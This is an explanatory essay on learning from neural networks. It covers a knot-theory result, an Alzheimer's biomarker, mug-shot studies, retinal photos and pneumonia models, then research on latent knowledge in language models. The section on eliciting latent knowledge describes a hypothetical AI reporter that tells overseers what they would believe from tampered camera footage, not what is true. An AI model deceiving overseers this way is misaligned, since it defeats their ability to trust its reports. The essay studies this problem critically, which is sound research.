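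Scientists would probably need that more definite kind of knowledge. In Newsroom America's account, Huckins notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that researchers would be unhappy with a method they couldn't fully explain to their peers. The physicist Mario Krenn says it would be a "dystopia" if physicists had solutions they couldn't understand, but he hopes that new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Newsroom America reports that Kim wants to try the teaching approach, though there is no guarantee it will work.

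Researchers could run a similar experiment in medicine. Doctors would estimate the risk for a dozen of the hospital's patients, study the network's estimates for the same patients, and then try a dozen new cases. The researchers would have to mark the doctors' answers by which patients later fell ill. If they marked them by agreement with the network, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero, doctors who had absorbed the network's mistakes would score as well as doctors who had learned something true about the illness.

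## Cases of discovery in science and medicine

The most complete case of knowledge extraction outside games comes from mathematics. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to find a link between two kinds of knot property, then proved a theorem about it. A proof settles whether a statement is true, which makes it a better test than trying out an idea in a chess game.

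### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop, like a tangled piece of string with its ends joined. Knots have invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however one bends or stretches the loop. Some invariants are geometric. For example, the space around most knots has a natural "hyperbolic" geometry, in which one can measure its volume. Others are algebraic, such as a knot's signature σ, which is always an even whole number. The two kinds come from different branches of mathematics, and nobody had connected the signature to hyperbolic geometry.

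The researchers suspected a connection, so they computed invariants for about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million larger random ones, and trained a small network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. The network was right for 78% of the knots held back for testing, against a baseline of 25%, and its errors were never larger than 2, the smallest possible error. This accuracy showed that the signature was related to the geometric measurements, but not how.

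They then used attribution. For each measurement xᵢ they calculated how much the network's error L would change if the measurement changed slightly, and averaged the size of that change over all the knots:

rᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Three measurements stood out, all describing the cusp, which is roughly the largest tube that fits around the knot. Cut open and flattened, the tube's surface is a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, runs around it. When λ is laid along the horizontal axis, it is a real number and μ is a complex number, so the three measurements are λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. A new network given only those three did about as well as the first.

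The next step was human. The mathematicians combined the three numbers into a quantity they called the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle, and it is zero for a rectangle. A companion paper, *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), calculates the slope for two knots.

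| Knot | λ | μ | Slope | Twice the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6₁ | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 1.83 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −18.61 | −16 |

The slope is close to twice the signature. A linear model using only the slope predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, the same as the network using all the measurements.

The researchers first conjectured that the gap between the two is limited by the knot's volume:

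|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

This conjecture is false, although several large data sets supported it. To look for counterexamples, the researchers built about 36,000 unusual knots by closing up braids, and some of these violated the conjecture. The companion paper explains that adding q full twists to three strands that run in the same direction changes the slope by about −9q and twice the signature by about −8q, so the gap between them grows with every twist. The volume, however, never exceeds a fixed limit. For any choice of c₁ and c₂, enough twists therefore make the gap larger than the conjecture allows.

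The corrected version, which they proved, is

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The injectivity radius measures, roughly, the width of the space around the knot at its narrowest point. It becomes small in heavily twisted knots, which makes the limit looser for those knots, as it needs to be. Its attribution score had also been among the next highest. From the knots computed so far, c must be at least 0.234, and the researchers conjecture that 0.3 is enough.

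The proof settles step 2, and the relationship was new to mathematicians and can be written on one line. Step 4 hardly matters, since the theorem would be true even if the attribution scores were wrong about the network. But the false conjecture is a warning for other fields. Heavily twisted knots are rare in random samples, so neither the network's accuracy nor more data of the same kind would have exposed the error. The mathematicians could construct the unusual cases they needed, but medical researchers seldom can.

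### Whether anyone had to open the network

DeepMind (2021) wrote that attribution had guided Marc Lackenby, one of the mathematicians, to the natural slope. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) broke the project into eleven steps and found machine learning in only two of them, training the network and picking out the three measurements. The data had about a dozen inputs, three of them relevant, and millions of examples, so he thought conventional statistics would probably have been enough. He also pointed out that everyone involved had a reason to play up the AI's role, because the AI had made the work famous.

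The companion paper partly supports Davis. Its introduction credits machine learning with revealing the link between the signature and the real part of μ. But its section on the data describes "initial scatter plots" of various invariants against one another, in which this link was the strongest and most surprising, so anyone who had drawn that plot could have seen it. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) later searched many more invariants and also reported that its most interesting results were relations between single invariants, which are the easiest kind to find by plotting.

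DeepMind's network was bigger than the problem required. *KAN* (2024) introduced a type of network built from adjustable curves that a person can inspect. One such network reached 81.6% accuracy on the knot data with about 200 parameters, compared with about 300,000 in DeepMind's network. An ordinary network with 60 parameters reached 80%. The inspectable network also ranked the inputs differently. According to *KAN*, DeepMind's attribution had put the imaginary part of μ first, but the real part alone gave 65.0% accuracy and the imaginary part alone 43.8%. The disagreement did no harm because both lists included all three numbers, but someone who had kept only the top entry could have ended up with the wrong one.

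Turning three numbers into a good formula was harder to automate. The most accurate formula that *KAN* extracted scored 84.0%, slightly better than the slope's 83.1% in the same test, but it was a complicated nest of exponentials and tangents that mathematicians would be unlikely to try to prove anything about. The program produced a formula resembling the slope only after the researchers told it to look for one polynomial divided by another.

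So the knot theorem shows that knowledge extraction can work end to end, but it is weak evidence that extraction was necessary. The second result in *Advancing mathematics* is better evidence. It concerns a conjecture from the 1980s that a certain polynomial, defined for a pair of permutations, depends only on the shape of a graph connecting them. Some of these graphs have 362,880 nodes, too many for anyone to spot a pattern by plotting columns of numbers. A network predicted the polynomial's coefficients fairly well, and attribution identified the parts of each graph that its predictions were most sensitive to. Edges that stand for swaps involving the first or last item appeared in those parts more often than expected, although the network had never received the edge labels.

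The mathematicians had not anticipated this. It led them to a way of splitting each graph into two simpler pieces, and they proved a formula that gives the polynomial from the pieces. Davis accepted that his point about conventional statistics did not apply here, but noted that the work required deep mathematical knowledge at almost every stage.

The formula did not settle the conjecture, because the proof covered only one particular split, and finding that split takes information that the graph alone does not contain. In May 2026, *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* still called the approach very promising. Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026) note in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* that OpenAI released a proof of the full conjecture in October 2026, in a large collection of manuscripts produced by an internal model.

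*PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model generates mathematical data, trains small networks on them, interprets the networks and turns the results into conjectures. One experiment directly tested what looking inside a network adds to studying its predictions. Two AI agents received the same predictions from a trained network, and each was asked to write a mathematical rule for making a certain choice. One agent also saw the results of interventions on the network's internal components. On 249 new pairs of examples, the rule written from predictions alone was right about both members of 174 pairs, and the rule written with the intervention results was right about both members of 214.

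The gap between 70% and 86% is too large to attribute to the choice of test pairs. But the experiment compared only one rule of each kind, and even two agents with the same information might have written rules of different quality. In the same study, sparse-autoencoder features gave no advantage over random combinations of the same activations. A classifier using the features scored 0.9854, where 1 is perfect, and one using the random combinations scored 0.9855.

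### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Medicine has no proofs, and its best-known recent case rests on far fewer examples. The start-up Prima Mente built Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente used Pleiades to process such fragments from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of them with Alzheimer's disease, and trained a classifier on the results to detect the disease. In January 2026, Goodfire and Prima Mente published an account of how the system detected it.

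The researchers first used probes on the last layer of Pleiades, which could read a fragment's methylation and length accurately but its origin in the genome less well. To see which information the classifier relied on, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradient attribution to find the features that mattered most for the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

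This surprised them, because earlier research had tied Alzheimer's to methylation and not to fragment length. They looked more closely and found that Pleiades arranges lengths along a U-shaped curve, with something distinctive around 167 DNA letters, the length of the DNA wound around a single protein spool in the cell nucleus plus a short linker. (Their results section puts a minimum of curvature there and their discussion a peak, so the detail is hard to interpret.)

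They then tried to do without Pleiades. They computed seven summaries of fragment length, such as the median and the share of short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate predictors. To choose among them, they drew 100 random resamples of the training patients and kept the predictors selected in at least 90 of them. They put the remaining eleven into a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. The resampling is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because all 100 resamples came from the same 81 people, so a coincidence in that group would show up in most of them.

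The real test used 25 people from another study. For comparison, the researchers applied the same selection procedure to methylation and to estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

| Predictors | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. If 12 of the 25 people had the disease, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 ways to pair a patient with a healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the patient scored higher in about 122 of those pairs. If one patient dropped from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUROC would fall by about 0.08.

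This is why the intervals are so wide. The one for fragment length lies just above 0.5, so the test probably does better than guessing in people like these. The intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference between the tests, so the difference has to be checked directly. The interval widths correspond to standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.13. If the two errors were independent, the difference of 0.23 would have a standard error of 0.16, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six if the tests were equally good. Both tests used the same 25 people, so the errors may be positively correlated, which would make the standard error of the difference smaller. The correlation would have to be about 0.5 for the difference to reach the usual threshold for significance. Fragment length looks like the better test, but the data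 do not establish that it beats methylation.

These results also don't show why the classifier works. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could track the disease itself or a confounder, some other difference between the groups. Blood handling is an obvious possibility, because white blood cells release long pieces of DNA if a sample stands too long before processing. The researchers reduced this risk by ranking each measurement within a person instead of using its absolute value, and success in a second group makes a quirk of one laboratory less likely. They also tried the combined classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51, and took this to suggest that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that did not work on a new data set would also score about 0.5. To tell which explanation is right, they would need samples from Alzheimer's patients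 processed in the same laboratory as the Parkinson's samples.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Prima Mente is a customer of Goodfire, which sells interpretability services and presents the work as a success story. Goodfire's *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built* calls it the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as Pleiades) and advertises the biomarkers as outperforming earlier ones. Goodfire's customer page, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, is more restrained, describing the biomarkers as still undergoing experimental validation, with a publication to follow. Until the publication appears, the finding is a promising hypothesis that has passed one small test.

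The final classifier uses nothing from Pleiades except some cut-offs for fragment length. Cancer researchers had been using fragment length since at least 2019, and someone who knew their work could have run the same 2,478 predictors on Alzheimer's patients without a neural network, though nobody had done so systematically. Goodfire describes its contribution as "hypothesis triage", a way of deciding what to test first, and that seems right. The sparse autoencoder drew attention to a familiar measurement that Alzheimer's researchers had overlooked, rather than revealing a new concept.

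### What judges respond to in a face

The nine features were easy to interpret because fragment length already had a name. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan worked on a case where the relevant quality had no name. They studied which defendants judges in a North Carolina county jailed before trial. A network given only the defendants' mug shots could account for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions. Race, age and the facial traits that psychologists usually study, such as how trustworthy someone looks, did not fully explain the network's predictions.

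A map of important pixels would not have helped much, since it can show that the cheeks matter without showing what about them matters. Ludwig and Mullainathan had ordinary people do the naming:

1. A second network generated realistic artificial faces and altered each one gradually, so that the first network's predicted chance of jail went up or down.
2. People looked at pairs of altered faces, guessed which one had the higher predicted chance, and learned whether they were right. They then described in their own words what distinguished the faces.
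3. Other people, who knew nothing about the predictions, rated real mug shots for the quality that the first group had named.
4. The researchers checked whether those ratings went along with the network's predictions and with what the judges had done.

The procedure first produced the label "well-groomed". When the researchers repeated it with grooming held constant, it produced "heavy-faced". Judges jailed defendants with either quality less often, which people who worked in the criminal justice system had not already known.

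The last two stages guard against imagined themes, which are also a risk when researchers label sparse-autoencoder features. A theme is kept only if strangers can recognise it in new photographs and it still predicts something. The procedure also builds in step 5, because it can only produce qualities that people can see and name. It will therefore miss anything in the network that people cannot put into words.

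The network learned a correlation between defendants' appearance and judges' decisions, which doesn't show which defendants were dangerous. Defendants who look unkempt in a mug shot may also have been drunk or homeless when the police arrested them, and a judge may have been responding to that. Court records alone can't show whether judges responded to grooming or to these other conditions. The researchers didn't examine individual activations, but they did need to calculate how changing an image would change the prediction. Nobody had thought to ask about grooming before seeing the altered faces.

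### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

Sometimes a network clearly uses a real signal that nobody can identify. In the 2018 paper *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google described a network they had trained on photographs of the back of the eye from more than 280,000 patients. Among other things, it could tell men from women with an AUROC of 0.97. Eye specialists could not do this and knew of no difference to look for.

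This was strong evidence for the superiority assumption. The patients' sex was on record, so the right answers were known, and the network also succeeded on patients from a separate data set. Its success was harder to explain, because its attention maps covered most of what is visible in such a photograph. They highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula (the central area responsible for sharp vision), with some signal spread over the rest of the retina.

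*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), by Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, narrowed down a little which parts of the retina differ by sex. On photographs from an eye hospital, their model was right 85% of the time when the fovea, the centre of the macula, was healthy and 69% of the time when it was diseased. The fovea therefore probably matters, though disease there may come with other changes to the eye that also lower accuracy.

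The best answer so far is from Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They studied visual explanations of a network trained on the same task and listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Nine of the 14 held up in a separate set of photographs, and five of those nine held up in another set. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

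Five of the 14 differences passed both rounds of testing, which is unlikely to be due to luck. If none of the differences had been real, and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, we would expect only about 0.04 of them to pass both (14 × 0.05 × 0.05). However, a longer network of vessels usually has more branches and covers more of the eye, so the five are not separate discoveries.

The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously done no better than chance or than people with no expertise. After the training, they did significantly better. This resembles the chess study, but with an important improvement: answers were checked against the patient's sex rather than the network's output. Someone could have measured the vessels of men and women without a network, but there was little reason to try before a network showed that a difference existed.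 Average differences of this kind fall far short of explaining an AUROC of 0.97, so much of what such networks use probably remains unexplained.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The asthma case mentioned earlier is the reverse of the retinal case, in which the machine could do something that doctors could not. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the mid-1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another model, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

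The doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they knew why the records suggested otherwise. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Suppose that without intensive care, 20% of patients with asthma and 10% of the others would die, and that intensive care cuts the rate for patients with asthma to 5%. The records would then show death rates of 5% and 10%, and a model trained on them would correctly predict that patients with asthma do better. If a hospital sent those patients home because of this prediction, their risk would go back up to 20%.

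Nobody had looked inside the neural network. Because the rules contained this pattern, the researchers assumed that the network probably did too. They could have corrected for asthma, but they were more worried about similar patterns that the rules had not revealed, so they decided not to use the network on patients.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to pneumonia data with a model designed to be readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each measurement, plus a few for pairs of measurements:

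log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Each f is a curve or small chart that a doctor can look at, and remove or redraw if it is misleading. The asthma pattern appeared again, and a history of chest pain or heart disease also appeared to lower the risk, presumably because those patients got help quickly. In this case the researchers could see the problem without a post-hoc explanation, and the model was at least as accurate as the less readable methods they tried on the same data.

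Two quite different kinds of model agreed about asthma, and any number of others trained on those patients would probably have agreed as well. This is a problem for a common idea about how to recognise real knowledge in a medical model. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, write that if a model gives consistent explanations for patients with the same disease, those explanations are more likely to reflect the disease's causes, especially if several independent models agree. Agreement does help against accidents of training, such as a model settling on one of two nearly identical proteins, but not against a pattern that is really in the records.

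The pattern did reflect a useful truth, that early intensive care saves many pneumonia patients. But a researcher who didn't know how hospitals treated asthma could have extracted the pattern faithfully and still concluded that asthma patients needed less care, because the model lacked the doctors' information about which patients had gone straight to intensive care.

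## Experiments on what language models hold but do not say

People can ask a language model questions in ordinary words, whereas nobody could ask the pneumonia network why it gave patients with asthma a low risk. They can also learn new things from a language model's answers, as mathematicians do from AI-written proofs. Looking inside the model is therefore worthwhile only if it holds information that its answers leave out, which researchers call latent knowledge.

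A language model may know things its builders don't, and it may represent things it doesn't state. Either can happen without the other. A model that represents Paris as the capital of France but answers "Lyon" has latent knowledge, though people already know the fact. If a model states an unknown fact when asked, the fact is new but not latent. Interpretability is needed to extract knowledge only when the information is both new to people and missing from the model's answers. Experiments seldom test that case, because researchers must know the right answers to score the results. Like the tests on planetary orbits, these experiments provide evidence about steps 1, 2 and 4.

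### A diamond and a camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give the standard statement of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of devices too complicated for the owners to understand. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes a camera's view of the vault and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The owners judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out actions whose predicted videos they like.

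Suppose that under one plan a thief tampers with the camera and takes the diamond, while the video still shows it on its pedestal. To predict that video, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, or it would have predicted an empty pedestal. The owners could try to get at that information by adding a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

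The owners can train the reporter only on cases they can judge, such as simple plans where any tampering is obvious. Two very different reporters would give the right answer in all of those cases.

- A direct translator converts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, this reporter finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
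- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

The honest reporter and the human simulator disagree only when the camera fools people, and the owners have no correct labels for those cases. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with two worlds that look identical on camera, though the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator gives the same answer in both. Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so fits the training data better than the honest reporter does.

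The same difficulty affects anyone who tries to learn from a model using a tool trained on human labels. The tool can match every label by learning what people believe, and it will then repeat those beliefs even where the model holds information that people lack.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They distinguish truthfulness, giving the true answer, from honesty, giving the answer that the system's own model of the world makes most probable. "Latent", in their usage, means hidden from whoever is asking. A drone and its operator may receive the same laser readings, for example, but only the drone can turn them into shapes and distances. The theorem concerns evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not favor any one of the systems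 that perform equally well in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

The proof covers only methods that depend on behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine a model's internals. But Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Concepts that only the machine represents would violate that assumption, and it is hard even to say what an honest answer about them would be.

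### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features share, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the activations with this structure.

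1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both versions through the language model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. This is meant to remove the difference between the two words themselves.
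4. Train a probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

The training uses no right answers. It reduces the average over all questions of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve that by always returning 0.5, so the second term rewards it for making one of the two probabilities small.

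| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same loss, so the method can sort statements into two groups but can't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe by whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, which requires known answers. They also describe a way to identify the true group without labels, in principle, using statements joined by "and".

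Across ten data sets and five models, the unsupervised probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label. One model, T5, accounted for nearly two-thirds of the net gain. A probe trained with the right answers reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that the unsupervised probes missed.

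Another test used prompts that began with wrongly answered questions, to encourage the models to keep giving wrong answers. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a probe can recover an answer that a model has but does not give.

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question and call it h, with h = 1 if the question has the property and h = 0 if it doesn't. For example, h could be 1 when the question has an even number of words. Now consider a probe that returns

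p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The first term of the loss becomes [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. The second is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also zero because one of the two numbers is always zero. The probe therefore achieves a perfect loss just by counting words. It answers no to "Are cats mammals?" because the question has three words, and yes to "Is iron a metal?" because it has four.

The theorem shows only that such a probe exists. A real probe is a simple function of the activations, so it may be unable to count words, and its probabilities can approach 0 and 1 but never reach them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what probes learn in practice. They gave a language model film reviews to classify as positive or negative, adding "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the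 probes identified the added word every time. The activations still contained the sentiment of the reviews, but the added word was more prominent.

In another version, the prompt described an expert called Alice and gave her opinion of each review, and the researchers chose these opinions at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. This resembles the human simulator, except that it arose without any human labels. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble separating what a model holds to be true from what a character in the text believes. Logical consistency is a poor test of the difference, because a person with firm and coherent false beliefs would satisfy the loss perfectly.

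### Answers that a model ranks first but does not give

These experiments left open how much a model holds beyond its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition that allows this to be measured. For a given question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and score each answer by some method. The degree of knowledge is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

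An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score. Under this definition, knowledge is a matter of degree and depends on the scoring method, which is sensible because it is hard to say what a network knows.

The researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question, had a language model mark them, and added the right answer by hand if it had not come up. The internal score came from a probe trained on other questions. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Two of the candidate answers were correct and four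 were wrong, giving eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Basis for the score | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe on the activations | 8 of 8 | 1 |

Across all questions, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and only 14% for Meta's Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

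Gekhman and colleagues describe a K of 1 as perfect knowledge, which overstates what the score shows. In the bus example, the probe ranked the answers correctly, giving "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465, "Volvo" 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065. But it rated every answer as more likely wrong than right, and it put "Volvo", a correct answer, only 0.015 above "BMW Group", a wrong one.

The correct answers that the model never generated are also of limited use for extraction, because the probe could recognise them only once the researchers, who already knew them, had put them on the list. When the probe chose from the model's own 1,000 answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. With the missing correct answers added, it would have been 32.0%. Someone looking for an unknown fact would need another source of candidates. That is feasible when the question is which company made a bus, since one could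 try every bus manufacturer, but much harder when the question is who someone's spouse is.

### How much was already in the output

More recent work suggests that much of the knowledge that looks hidden in a model is already in its output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from some premises. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, which looks like latent knowledge.

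The researchers then compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" before answering. The difference between those scores had an AUROC of 0.89. The model favoured "yes" in every case, but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy to 81%, and including four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%. Neither fix required looking at the activations. In a related model with 8 billion parameters, the probe reached 0.989 and the output scores 0.980, so the probe could add almost nothing.

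Gekhman and colleagues compared rankings, which don't change when a cut-off moves, so a badly placed cut-off can't explain the gap they found. Their external scores were also already output probabilities. The tasks differ too, since checking a stated argument is unlike recalling an obscure fact. But Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote their own answers, a classifier given only ten surface features of the answer's text did at least as well as probes. The main comparison in *Inside-Out* includes no such classifier, so some of its gap may arise because the probe learned from labelled answers how correct ones tend to look.

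The largest recent comparison is *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026). It used 50 labelled questions to find the direction in the activations that separates correct from incorrect answers, in 12 models with up to 14.8 billion parameters. On three tests of general knowledge, this direction was 3.4 to 26.0 points less accurate than the model's own choice of a lettered option in all 36 combinations of model and test.

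The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where the direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by as much as 41.3 points. Burns and colleagues had in mind this kind of case, in which a model trained on human text repeats human errors while representing more accurate answers internally. However, a direction calculated from the answers without the questions kept 96% of the accuracy, so most of the advantage seems to come from recognising which statements sound true. The outputs of larger models come to match the direction's accuracy, and the advantage disappeared with Qwen2.5-14B.

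Studies have found small gains from using activations to predict a model's mistakes. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding activations to a predictor based on the output raised its AUROC by between 0.0016 and 0.0596. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations were at most three percentage points more accurate than simple facts about the prompt, a difference within the noise. That paper suggests this is because whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. A model's computation does produce its decision to refuse a question, so the activations must encode that decision. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling what it has learned. When it builds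 a false answer from learned associations, its activations look much like those for a true one.

Even a successful probe may not be detecting information private to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, probes that read a different model's activations did about as well as probes that read the model's own. The researchers suspect that models tend to get the same questions right, which would hide any private signal. If so, the probes could also succeed by recognising easy questions.

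*Revealing economic facts* (2025) has the most promising result for extraction. A linear model trained on a language model's activations and a few dozen known economic statistics often estimated other statistics more accurately than the language model did when asked. The advantage was clearest for less common statistics, and it held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A linear model trained on figures for large areas could also estimate figures for smaller areas within them, usually more accurately than the language model's own answers. An economist could use this method to estimate figures that nobody has, which would bring step 3 within reach. The estimates might rest on a place's resemblance to richer or poorer ones rather than on stored facts, but they could still be useful, and a survey could check them.

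There is therefore sometimes a gap between what models represent and what they state. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), for example, found separate directions for whether a maths problem is solvable and for what a model says about its solvability. But the gap is often small, and the two studies that compared model sizes most directly found that it shrank as models grew. The size of the gap in today's best models is unknown, because nearly all of this evidence comes from far smaller ones.

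### Tools that describe activations in words

A probe can detect only the property it was trained to detect. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in ordinary language, which would make step 5 much easier. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take an activation as input and answer free-form questions about it. Its training data come from cases where researchers can tell from the text what the activation should contain, so the limits of human labels still apply.

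In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reduced this dependence with a two-part tool they built at Anthropic. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a short English text, and a reconstructor turns that text alone back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². English replaces the learned list of features in a sparse autoencoder, as described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, the text must have carried most of the activation's information.

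But the text need not carry that information in its ordinary meaning, because nothing in the loss stops the two parts from developing a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both parts on another language model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and they penalised the verbalizer for drifting from its earlier style. Training on the summaries alone allowed the tool to account for 30% to 40% of the variation in activations, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. Starting with summaries keeps the descriptions readable, but it also steers them towards concepts that people already have words for. If a model had a concept that only machines represent, the tool would probably leave it in the unexplained 20% to 40% or describe it as something familiar.

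The researchers tested some descriptions by changing the activations they described. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the tool's description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation, and applied that change to the model. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, though such steering worked only about half the time.

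In another case, early versions of the same model sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The finding was useful, new to the builders and confirmed by the data, but it was about the model's training rather than the subjects the model had learned.

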